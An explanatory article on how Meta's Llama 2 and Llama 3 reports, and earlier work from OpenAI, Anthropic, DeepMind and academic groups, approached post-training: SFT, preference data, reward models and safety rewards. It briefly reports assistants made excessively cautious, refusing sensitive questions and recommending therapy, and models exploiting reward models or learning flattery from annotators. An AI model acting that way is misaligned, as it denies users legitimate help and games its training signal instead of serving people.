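# What Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 reports revealed about industrial post-training, and how outside research responded

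## What did outsiders know about post-training before Llama 2?

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after pretraining, and its purpose is to make the model a useful and safe assistant. In pretraining, a developer trains a neural network on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and code, only to predict the next token from the ones before it. The resulting base model does little except continue text. Nathan Lambert illustrates the difference in *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, using the opening words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 gives George W. Bush's name, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a post-trained model of the same size, answers in a sentence, adds the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

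Meta published two long technical reports on how it post-trains its models. The first, in July 2023, covered Llama 2, a family of models whose parameters anyone could download, and its assistant version, Llama 2-Chat. The second, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, followed in July 2024 and covered the Llama 3.1 Instruct models, at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. How much of their content was new depends on three things that are easily confused: what companies had already published, what academic groups had the resources to reproduce, and what those groups believed was enough for good post-training.

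### InstructGPT's three steps

The published template came from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described how they turned GPT-3, a base model with up to 175 billion parameters, into a set of instruction-following models called InstructGPT. They took a method from earlier work on summarising text and extended it to nearly everything that customers asked for. The team used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the models on OpenAI's website.

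The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI assembled about 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors, and trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers. The loss, which is the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the contractor's answer, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ in that answer and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The term $\pi_\theta(\cdot)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to that token. This is the pretraining objective again, restricted to the tokens of good answers.

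People can often tell which of two answers is better when they could not easily have written either, and the second step makes use of that. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from OpenAI's own models. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. On this preference data the team trained a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For each pair, training minimises

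$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the reward model with parameters $\phi$, $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred, and $y_l$ is the one the contractor rejected. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns the difference between their scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two answers score the same, the model gives the preferred answer a 50% chance of being chosen, and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the chance is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it. OpenAI used this freedom to shift the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0.

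Disagreement among the judges limits how well a reward model can do. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When OpenAI held back some contractors' judgements from training, its reward models predicted those judgements with about 70% accuracy.

The third step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) proper. It used another 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The aim is to maximise

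$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r_\phi(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts $x$ from the dataset $D$ and answers $y$ that the model under training, $\pi_\theta$, writes to them. The first term inside the brackets is the reward. The second is the KL penalty, named for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the answer's probability under the current model with its probability under $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, the model from step one, which stays frozen. If an answer has become twice as likely as it was after SFT, the penalty is $0.69\beta$, where the constant $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. Without a penalty of this kind, the model tends to find answers that the reward model scores highly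 but people do not like, because the reward model only approximates what people prefer. OpenAI also found that PPO training made its models worse at some standard language tasks, and reduced the damage by mixing in updates on ordinary pretraining text.

PPO is more complex than SFT because it uses four networks: the model being trained, a frozen copy of the SFT model, the reward model, and a value function that estimates what score to expect. But contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. Training the largest InstructGPT with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

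### What Anthropic added in April 2022

Ouyang and colleagues noted that a team could repeat the second and third steps, collecting new comparisons on its latest model each time, but most of their own comparisons were of answers from SFT models. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) repeated these steps more fully in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split the human work into two tasks with separate datasets. In the helpfulness task, crowdworkers asked a model for help with anything they liked and picked the better of two replies at each turn. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* reply. The data came in three tranches, grouped by the kind of model that produced the replies.

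| Model that wrote the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial 52-billion-parameter model, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model with rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, replaced roughly every week for five weeks | 22,000 | none |

Anthropic used rejection sampling to gather better data. The model drafted several replies, most often 16, and the crowdworker saw those that an early reward model scored highest. In the Llama reports, the same term refers to a training method in which the developer fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring drafts.

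The weekly loop addressed a weakness in reward models, which became unreliable at high scores because few answers in their training data were that good. A newly trained assistant wrote answers near the top of the range, so comparisons between them supplied the missing data. A new reward model trained on both old and new data could then guide the next assistant. To check that the benefit did not come just from having more data, Bai and colleagues trained two assistants on helpfulness datasets of equal size, one from the first tranche only and one from an even mixture of all three. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant.

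They also asked whether one reward model could score both helpfulness and harmlessness. A model trained on only one of the two datasets did far worse than chance on the other, as one would expect if harmless answers are often unhelpful and helpful ones sometimes harmful. A single model trained on the mixture learned both, and larger models did so more easily. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times its normal weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter one. This matters for judging Llama 2, whose developers chose two separate reward models more than a year later.

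Bai and colleagues also published some of the difficulties they met. Earlier in the project, their assistants had answered any remotely sensitive question with exaggerated caution and recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. They traced this partly to their own instructions, which had crowdworkers always choose the worse reply. The resulting data showed what to avoid but not what a good answer to a harmful request looks like. Small models were also hard to keep stable under PPO, so some runs ended early. Of the prompts used in the RLHF stage, 137,000 came from the human data and 369,000 were generated by a language model, so model-written training material was already part of a company's published recipe in 2022.

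Anthropic released the helpfulness comparisons with the paper and promised to release the rest. According to Lambert, the dataset became widely used in open research. But in 2024 he wrote in Interconnects, a newsletter on language models, that the open community had largely not reproduced iterative RLHF, the process that produced the dataset.

### What academic groups could afford

Academic groups needed a strong base model before they could attempt any of this, and they got one in early 2023, when Meta released LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, for non-commercial use. They also needed training data. At Stanford, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, generated it with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They showed the model examples from a set of 175 human-written instructions with answers, and prompted it for more until they had 52,000. This cost under $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter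 LLaMA on this data took three hours and cost under $100. The five student authors then compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The result surprised them, and they warned that the test was small and that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003.

LMSYS, a team from several universities, trained *Vicuna* (2023) in a similar way, using about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost about $300. The team reported that Vicuna reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, based on GPT-4's scores for answers to 80 questions, but called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) questioned conclusions of this kind and tested them by training models to imitate ChatGPT, using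 different sources and amounts of data.

Researchers learned little about RLHF from building these models. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with PPO, and the Stanford group copied that model's outputs without running PPO itself.

The volunteers of OpenAssistant, an open-source project, tried to collect the human data directly. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reported that over 13,500 volunteers had contributed to a collection of 161,443 messages in 35 languages. The project used rankings from this collection to train reward models and then ran RLHF, but the results were disappointing. For a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, RLHF raised the score in one ranking of chatbots from 979 to 1,068 but lowered its score on a programming test from 0.20 to 0.15. Kilcher and colleagues suspected that the data was the cause, because their volunteers had ranked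 replies written by other volunteers, whereas OpenAI's contractors had ranked replies written by the model about to be trained.

A second Stanford project, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), supports that suspicion but does not prove it, because the two projects differed in model size, prompts and tuning as well as in data. Dubois, Li and colleagues paid crowdworkers to compare 10,000 pairs of answers, all from the group's own fine-tuned LLaMA 7B. Human judges preferred the fine-tuned model to text-davinci-003 44% of the time before PPO on this data and 55% of the time after it. Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring of many sampled answers, which is close to what Meta would call rejection sampling, reached only 46%. Part of the gain from PPO probably came from length, since the average answer more than doubled in length and the judges liked longer answers. The common impression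 that PPO was beyond academic groups is too strong, since one group ran it on a single machine with eight graphics processors, generally in under two hours.

The human comparisons for that experiment cost $3,000, or 30 cents each. At that price, Anthropic's roughly 160,000 comparisons would have cost about $50,000, and the true cost must have been higher, since Anthropic's workers also had to write their side of each conversation. That is a large but not impossible sum for a university group. The weekly loop also requires a standing pool of workers and a new model ready for them to talk to every few days. Dubois and colleagues named two further obstacles, the lack of reliable automatic evaluation and the lack of tested code for the existing methods. To collect comparisons at about a fiftieth of the price, they used language models in place of crowdworkers.

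Outsiders complained that companies had published too little about their training methods. The 2022 papers were detailed, but by mid-2023 outsiders could not tell how far companies had moved on from the early-2022 practices they described. OpenAI had only recently revealed which of its instruction-following models were trained with PPO, and text-davinci-002, which already worked very well, was not one of them. Some people concluded that reinforcement learning might not matter much. LMSYS also said that the unclear details of ChatGPT's training hindered open research.

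### What they took to be enough

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was the strongest statement of the belief that a small amount of data would be enough. The researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples: 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, 200 that they wrote themselves and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They used no preference data or reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers judged the answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and at least as good as text-davinci-003's in 65%. The researchers used these results to argue for what they called the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. The view was also held within industry, as most of the researchers worked at Meta AI, and the paper appeared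 two months before the Llama 2 report.

The evidence that a small number of demonstrations was enough was reasonable, and better than the evidence that preference data was unnecessary. Dubois and colleagues found no gain from training on 52,000 examples instead of 10,000, and their human judges slightly preferred the model trained on fewer. But that result doesn't show whether preference data adds something that demonstrations cannot, and in the same experiments preference data added 11 percentage points. The *LIMA* results also look less favourable when GPT-4's wins are counted, since its answer was clearly preferred 57% of the time. Safety was weaker still. With 13 examples of how to handle objectionable requests in its training data, the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, and to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent.

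Among people who did intend to use preference data, the rule of thumb was 10,000 good instructions and 100,000 preferences. Lambert recalled in Interconnects having repeated it many times. The rule evidently came from what two companies had done by the spring of 2022. OpenAI had used 13,000 prompts for SFT, and Anthropic had collected about 160,000 comparisons. (OpenAI's 33,000 ranked prompts imply at least 200,000 pairs, so the figure of 100,000 preferences is low if one counts pairs and high if one counts prompts.) The rule was a fair summary of that work but a much weaker guide to how much data was worth having, because neither company had found a point at which more preferences stopped helping. Bai and colleagues had reported that the accuracy of their reward models rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling of the data produced a similar improvement.

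By 2024 Lambert thought the details of those early papers were far from current practice. He estimated, partly from rumour, that Meta had probably spent $10 million to $20 million or more on preference data for Llama 3.1.

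## What human feedback did Meta collect, and how much?

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reported that Meta had collected 27,540 demonstrations for SFT and 1,418,091 comparisons. The number of demonstrations is within a factor of three of the old rule of thumb, while the number of comparisons is fourteen times larger. Meta's team initially wanted more demonstrations but changed its mind during the project.

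### The annotator's task

An annotator wrote a prompt and received two answers, sampled from two different variants of the model at varying temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of each token is). The annotator had to pick one answer and rate it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta preferred pairs to longer rankings like OpenAI's mainly because it wanted as many different prompts as possible.

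Helpfulness and safety were separate tasks with separate guidelines. In the safety task, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke an unsafe answer, then picked the safer of two answers, whereas Anthropic had asked its annotators to pick the more harmful one. Meta also labelled whether each answer was safe. Both answers were safe in 47% of the safety comparisons, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred answer was safe in the remaining 18%. Meta left out any comparison in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

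Little of this protocol was new. According to Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's workers had compared replies on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to pick one reply and rate their preference at one of four strengths. Anthropic then used only the choice of reply for training, whereas Meta also used the strength of the preference to train its reward models.

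Meta was selective about whose preferences it recorded. Candidate annotators took four tests, which covered grammar, reading comprehension, writing and judgement. In one, they graded and ranked answers across 31 questions and passed only if they agreed with Meta's team on more than 26. Another required 80% agreement with Meta's criteria on questions that included sensitive topics and the ranking of answers. The comparisons therefore reflect a narrower set of preferences than those of people in general, because Meta chose annotators partly for sharing its standards.

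### Fourteen weekly batches

The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last as Meta brought in more annotators and they worked faster. More than half of the comparisons came from the final four batches. In the table, an example means a conversation up to and including one answer.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Turns per conversation | Tokens per example | Tokens per answer |
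|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 122,387 | 3.0 | 252 | 88 |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 43,966 | 3.0 | 153 | 46 |
| Llama 2, first batch | 5,561 | 4.4 | 547 | 159 |
| Llama 2, last batch | 249,356 | 4.3 | 1,008 | 259 |
| Llama 2, all batches | 1,418,091 | 3.9 | 799 | 234 |

Meta had 8.5 times as many comparisons as Anthropic's two public datasets combined. Its examples were also much longer, so it had about 30 times as many tokens, roughly 1.1 billion compared with 37 million.

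Touvron and colleagues reported that answers grew steadily longer, while the average number of turns fell from 4.4 in the first batch to 3.6 in the eighth and ninth, then recovered to 4.3. These figures do not fit well with their explanation that the examples grew longer because Meta was trying to collect more multi-turn conversations. The prompts probably became harder too, because Meta told annotators to start with simple requests and move towards complex ones that would teach the model new skills. Reward scores for answers to each batch's prompts declined over time, as one would expect if the prompts were getting harder.

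Like Anthropic's loop, the weekly schedule was meant to keep the reward model accurate on the assistant's newest answers. Before each new round of training, Meta gathered comparisons of answers from its latest models. It drew one answer from the previous version and one from the new version, so the annotators' choices also showed, without extra work, whether the new model was better.

This kind of schedule is demanding for the buyer. Lambert describes a typical small contract as weekly deliveries for six weeks, costing about $500,000. The buyer uses the early batches largely to calibrate the instructions, and discards more of them than of later batches. A team without working training and evaluation code cannot use the data while it is fresh, and may pay for comparisons of answers from models it has little confidence in. A university group that could afford one such contract could easily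 have wasted the money.

### Why Meta stopped buying demonstrations

Touvron and colleagues wrote that many on the team had at first preferred supervised annotation, "attracted by its denser signal". A demonstration gives the model a target for every token of an answer, while a comparison shows only which of two whole answers was better. Reinforcement learning also had a reputation for instability.

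Thomas Scialom, who led post-training for both Llama 2 and Llama 3, gave a fuller account on the podcast Latent Space in July 2024. He had an annotation budget "in millions of dollars" and no published guide to spending it. He did not know whether he needed 100,000 annotations or 10 million, or how often to retrain the models. He first planned to buy another 100,000 demonstrations and add a modest amount of preference data, because everyone else was doing that.

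Meta had already found that more demonstrations did not necessarily help. It had started with public instruction data, and its results improved notably when it set aside millions of those examples in favour of several thousand better ones from its own vendors. Even paid demonstrations produced models of markedly different quality, depending on the vendor and annotation platform.

The team then examined 180 examples by hand, comparing the annotators' answers with samples from the model it had trained on such answers. It was surprised to find that the model's answers were often competitive with the annotators'. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540 and put more effort into comparisons. The same happened with safety. The model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's, and Meta switched to comparisons after only a few thousand safety demonstrations.

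The check covered only 180 examples, and Touvron and colleagues published no score for it. Scialom later made a stronger claim, recalling that the model's answer was better most of the time. Under either account, it was reasonable for Meta to stop collecting human-written answers, because a model has little to gain from imitating answers no better than its own. But the check could not show that comparisons would work better, and Meta relied on a further argument for that.

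### Can people judge better than they write?

Some annotators write poor answers, and even good annotators sometimes do. The argument is that a model that imitates them learns the poor answers along with the good, and cannot be expected to exceed the best writer among them. Comparisons, on this view, avoid both problems. Scialom gave the example that he could not write a good haiku about language models, but could tell which of two he preferred. If annotators can recognise answers better than any they could write, their choices can push a model beyond their own ability.

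Meta's data supports this when one answer is clearly better. Its helpfulness reward model correctly predicted 81% of annotators' choices in held-out comparisons marked "significantly better". Accuracy fell to 68% for "better", 61% for "slightly better" and 55% for the lowest level, where guessing would give 50%. Overall accuracy was 63%. The safety reward model's accuracy on safety comparisons fell from 94% to 55% across the same levels. The reward models may account for part of the decline, but Touvron and colleagues noted that annotators also agreed less on close pairs.

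In its later evaluations, Meta had three people judge each pair of answers and measured their agreement with a statistic that equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The score was between 0.37 and 0.55 for helpfulness, with lower values when the two models were evenly matched. It was between 0.70 and 0.95 for safety, where raters scored individual answers for violations. Helpfulness judgements are therefore noisy. The claim that people differ less when comparing answers than when writing them is plausible but unmeasured, since Meta gave no equivalent figure for writing.

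The advantage also shrinks as the models improve. The share of comparisons in the lowest category rose sharply over the 14 batches because annotators were increasingly choosing between two good answers. Each informative comparison therefore took more annotation to obtain.

Annotators can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Lambert lists several biases that pass from annotators into models, including preferences for long answers, particular formatting and flattery. In Meta's comparison of Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT, annotators similarly preferred Llama 2-Chat's answers for their style on some factual questions that both models answered correctly.

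Meta did not report an experiment that would settle the matter by spending the same sum on demonstrations in one arm and comparisons in the other. The nearest evidence comes from Dubois and colleagues, who found that comparisons helped and extra demonstrations did not. Together with Meta's results, this makes a good case for comparisons in ordinary conversation. The case is weaker for tasks such as programming, because if both of the model's programs are wrong, choosing the less bad one does not show it how to write a correct one. Scialom said on Latent Space that one would expect demonstrations to be the better choice for code, since an answer is either correct or not, but that human programmers make mistakes too and the question was still open.

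### What changed for Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says that after choosing between two answers, annotators could improve the one they preferred, either by editing it directly or by giving the model feedback and having it revise its own text. Some prompts therefore had three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Scialom presented this as a compromise between demonstrations and comparisons. Annotators still don't write from scratch, but the data can now contain a better answer than either of the model's attempts.

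For Llama 3, Meta also stopped training on weak preferences. Annotators still used four levels of strength, but Meta kept only the comparisons marked "significantly better" or "better", both for its reward model and for DPO. Llama 2's reward models had trained on all four levels and predicted the weaker preferences poorly, so the change was sensible, although it meant paying annotators for judgements that Meta then discarded. The team did not report how many judgements it discarded.

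Meta collected feedback for Llama 3 over six rounds, making the prompts more complex as the model improved and targeting areas where it lagged. The average example grew to 1,042 tokens. The feedback also covered code, reasoning and languages other than English, which Llama 2's annotators had not worked on.

| Llama 3 preference data | Share of comparisons | Turns per conversation | Tokens per example |
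|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 82.0% | 4.1 | 1,000 |
| Coding | 6.9% | 3.2 | 1,621 |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 1.6 | 708 |
| Multilingual | 5.2% | 1.8 | 1,299 |

General English included factual questions, precise instruction following, and conversations in which annotators wrote a system prompt (standing instructions given before a conversation) and checked whether the model followed it. For code and for languages other than English, Meta trained specialist versions of the model and used them to collect better annotations.

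Tool use needed a different procedure because the model may send several messages before it answers, for example to run a search and then to reason about the results. Annotators compared two candidate messages at each step and edited one if both had major problems. The model then continued the conversation from the chosen or edited message. Annotators began with single-turn tasks and moved on to tasks that required several steps and data analysis.

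The table has shares but no counts because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, unlike the Llama 2 report, does not give the total number of comparisons. Without that total, the paper does not show whether Meta collected more preference data for Llama 3 than for Llama 2, or how many coding comparisons the 6.9% represents.

### What the comparisons cost

Scialom's "millions of dollars" for Llama 2's annotation budget is the closest thing to a figure from inside Meta. The other figures are estimates by Lambert, who was outside the company. In Interconnects' *Llama 2*, he estimated that the preference data cost about $25 million at market rates. He lowered the estimate to about $8 million in Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* because he had overlooked that each prompt led to a conversation of about four turns.

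A total of $8 million would be about $5.60 per comparison. At the 30 cents that Dubois and colleagues paid, Meta's whole collection would have cost about $425,000. The prices are for different work, since Meta's annotators wrote prompts, held conversations and had to pass its tests. Still, the gap shows how much any estimate depends on the assumed price.

Lambert's later estimate for Llama 3.1, published in Interconnects, was $10 million to $20 million or more. He based it on the Llama 2 numbers and on rumours. It covers only the final model, so it may leave out extensive experiments and evaluation. Meta did not publish a count of comparisons for Llama 3.1, so outsiders cannot repeat even the rough multiplication that was possible for Llama 2. The estimate is best read as an order of magnitude, particularly as Lambert had already cut his Llama 2 figure by more than half.

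Meta also did not know how much human feedback to buy. When it stopped collecting data for Llama 2, its reward models were still becoming more accurate as data was added. A year later, Scialom said on Latent Space that he still had no better idea of how much was needed, but that the gains had not yet levelled off.

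## Why did Llama 2 use two reward models?

Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons in separate tasks, then trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Touvron and colleagues justified this by citing Anthropic's finding that the two qualities sometimes trade off, which they thought could make it hard for one model to judge both.

If a user asks how to make a bomb, detailed instructions are the more helpful answer and a refusal is the safer one. Annotators can therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders, depending on whether they are judging helpfulness or safety. A single reward model would have to detect whether a prompt sought something harmful and, if so, apply a different standard. Meta plotted both models' scores for answers in its safety test set. Some safe answers scored high for safety and low for helpfulness, and some unsafe answers did the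 reverse. The plots confirm that the two scores can conflict, but they are weak evidence that one model could not have handled both kinds of prompt.

### Training the two models

Both reward models started as copies of the chat model, with the layer that predicts the next token replaced by one that outputs a single number. Meta wanted the reward models to have the same knowledge as the chat model, because a reward model with less knowledge might give high scores to false statements.

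Meta trained both reward models on a mix of helpfulness and safety comparisons, and their training data differed mainly in its proportions. For the helpfulness model, Meta combined all of its helpfulness comparisons with an equal amount of data sampled from its safety comparisons and public datasets. The safety model's data was 90% Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data, and 10% helpfulness comparisons. That 10% was especially useful for pairs in which both answers were safe, presumably because the better answer then depends on qualities other than safety.

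Meta also changed the loss. For the helpfulness model, it used the annotators' ratings of how strongly they preferred an answer to set a margin $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l) - m\big)$$

Suppose an annotator rated one answer "significantly better" than another, and the reward model already scores it two points higher. Without a margin, the loss is 0.13 and training changes little. With a margin of 1 the loss is 0.31, and with a margin of 3 it is 1.31, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Meta tried two sets of margins and measured accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons.

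| Margins, from strongest to weakest preference | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The margins raised accuracy by about half a percentage point overall and by at most 1.6 points on the clearest pairs. They also pushed the scores towards two extremes. This could be a problem for PPO, which Touvron and colleagues noted can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of rewards.

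Meta added a term to the safety model's loss that trained it to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. Accuracy on safety comparisons rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe answers that scored below 0.5 rose from 73% to 90%. The second improvement was probably more important, because Meta needed a cut-off between safe and unsafe scores to combine the two models, and the comparison loss alone does not set one.

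### Combining the scores

PPO needs a single reward for each answer. Meta converted both models' outputs to scores between 0 and 1 and chose between them with this rule:

$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is tagged as risky or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ is the helpfulness score. Meta had tagged the prompts in its dataset that might lead to unsafe answers. It applied the logit function, $\log\frac{R_c}{1-R_c}$, to the chosen score, $R_c$, which maps values between 0 and 1 back onto the whole number line. It then whitened the results, shifting and rescaling them to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Whitening made training more stable and kept the reward in proportion to the KL penalty.

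Suppose an untagged prompt has two answers. Answer A scores 0.10 for safety and 0.90 for helpfulness, and answer B scores 0.60 for safety and 0.70 for helpfulness. A's safety score is below the 0.15 threshold, so its reward is that score, 0.10. B's safety score is above the threshold, so its reward is its helpfulness score, 0.70. The logits of these rewards are −2.20 and 0.85, so B is rewarded more even though A is more helpful. If the prompt had a risk tag, the rewards would be the safety scores alone, 0.10 and 0.60.

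Meta chose the threshold to give few false alarms. On its safety test set, 89% of the answers scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored that low. The tags matter because the threshold alone would miss the other 45%. On everyday prompts, where unsafe answers are rarer, false alarms probably make up more than 11% of the answers below the threshold.

The rule also makes the reward jump at the safety threshold. On an untagged prompt, an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.90 gets a reward of 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, but 0.90 if its safety score is 0.16. In logits, the reward rises from −1.82 to 2.20. Above the threshold, further gains in safety don't increase the reward. An answer with a safety score of 0.14 can even get a higher reward than a perfectly safe one with a helpfulness score of 0.05. Such cases may have been too rare to matter, but Touvron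 and colleagues did not compare the rule with any alternative.

### Do Meta's accuracies support separation?

Each model was the better judge in its own field, both on Meta's data and on Anthropic's.

| Test data | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, helpfulness | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Meta, safety | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 72.0% | 55.4% |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 71.0% | 74.7% |

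Each reward model was more accurate than the other on its own kind of data. Touvron and colleagues suggested that tension between helpfulness and safety might explain this, and concluded that separate models made the task easier. But the helpfulness model was only 1.7 percentage points less accurate than the safety model on Meta's safety data, while the safety model was 7 points less accurate than the helpfulness model on Meta's helpfulness data. On safety pairs where one response was marked "significantly better", the helpfulness model was still right 89.9% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the safety model.

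Part of the 1.7-point gap comes from the extra loss term rather than from using separate models. Without that term, the safety model scored 63.7%, only 0.9 points above the helpfulness model. Meta had the safety labels, so it could have used the same term in a single model.

The helpfulness model could nearly have served both purposes, because its training mixture included safety comparisons. It was the most accurate model on helpfulness and nearly the most accurate on safety. A little more safety data might have closed the remaining gap, or it might have reduced accuracy on helpfulness. Finding out would require a third model, trained to do both jobs as well as possible. The appendix tests the margin and the extra safety term but has no such baseline, so Meta's accuracies don't show how much training two separate models helped.

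The closest test to the missing experiment is Bai and colleagues' mixed-data test, in which a single model learned preferences for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and larger models did so more easily. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters and Meta's had up to 70 billion, so at Meta's scale the conflict between the two preferences was a weaker reason to use separate reward models than the Llama 2 report suggests.

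Separate scores were also practical because the threshold rule needs a separate safety score. With two models, a developer can revise the safety standard without retraining the helpfulness model. A single network with two outputs could also have supplied both scores, but changing one might have affected the other.

### Earlier systems with a separate safety reward

DeepMind had published a similar design ten months before Llama 2. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) described Sparrow, an assistant that could search the web for evidence. In one task, human raters chose the best of several replies. In another, they tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, such as a ban on threatening statements or financial advice, and recorded whether it had. DeepMind trained a preference model on the choices and a rule model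 on the records of violations. Both models started from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model.

Sparrow's reward was the sum of the preference score and the average score across the rules, plus small automatic rewards for valid and concise replies. DeepMind first rescaled the two models' outputs to similar ranges. In a sum, a high helpfulness score can make up for a low safety score. Ignoring the rescaling, an answer with 0.10 for safety and 0.90 for helpfulness totals 1.00 and beats one with 0.30 and 0.60, which totals 0.90. On an untagged prompt, Meta's rule reverses that order, giving the first answer a reward of 0.10 and the second 0.60.

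Glaese and colleagues also tested what the rule model contributed. Training on the preference score alone produced replies that people liked much more but that broke more rules. Adding either the rule score or adversarial prompts reduced the violations, and adding both reduced them most. People still clearly preferred the resulting model to the starting model. This is good evidence for rewarding safety as well as preference, but it doesn't show whether the safety signal needs its own model, since DeepMind did not train one reward model on both kinds of data.

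Extra models also take up memory. DeepMind saved memory by freezing the lower 64 layers of Chinchilla and training only the top 16, so the reward models and the assistant could share most of their parameters. This let DeepMind run five models at once during reinforcement learning.

OpenAI described a separate safety reward before Meta did. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published four months before Llama 2, describes rule-based reward models that supplied an additional reward during PPO. Meta's version differed mainly in training the safety model on a large set of general safety comparisons and in switching between the two models' scores at a threshold.

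### What later experiments found

Three months after Llama 2, Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University tested the separation of helpfulness and harmlessness more directly in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They started with a reproduction of Alpaca 7B and had crowdworkers judge the same pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. The cost model also learned from labels of safe and unsafe answers, so that a cost above zero meant an answer was unsafe.

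They then treated safety as a limit to respect and helpfulness as the quantity to maximise. Training solves

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \geq 0} \big[ -J_R(\theta) + \lambda J_C(\theta) \big]$$

where $J_R$ is the average helpfulness reward and $J_C$ is the average cost plus a constant that sets how strict the limit is. The weight $\lambda$ changes during training. It rises while the model's answers are over the limit, which makes harm more expensive, and falls once they are within it, so that training can concentrate on helpfulness. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the group's test prompts had fallen from 53% to 2.5%, and human judges also rated the answers as more helpful.

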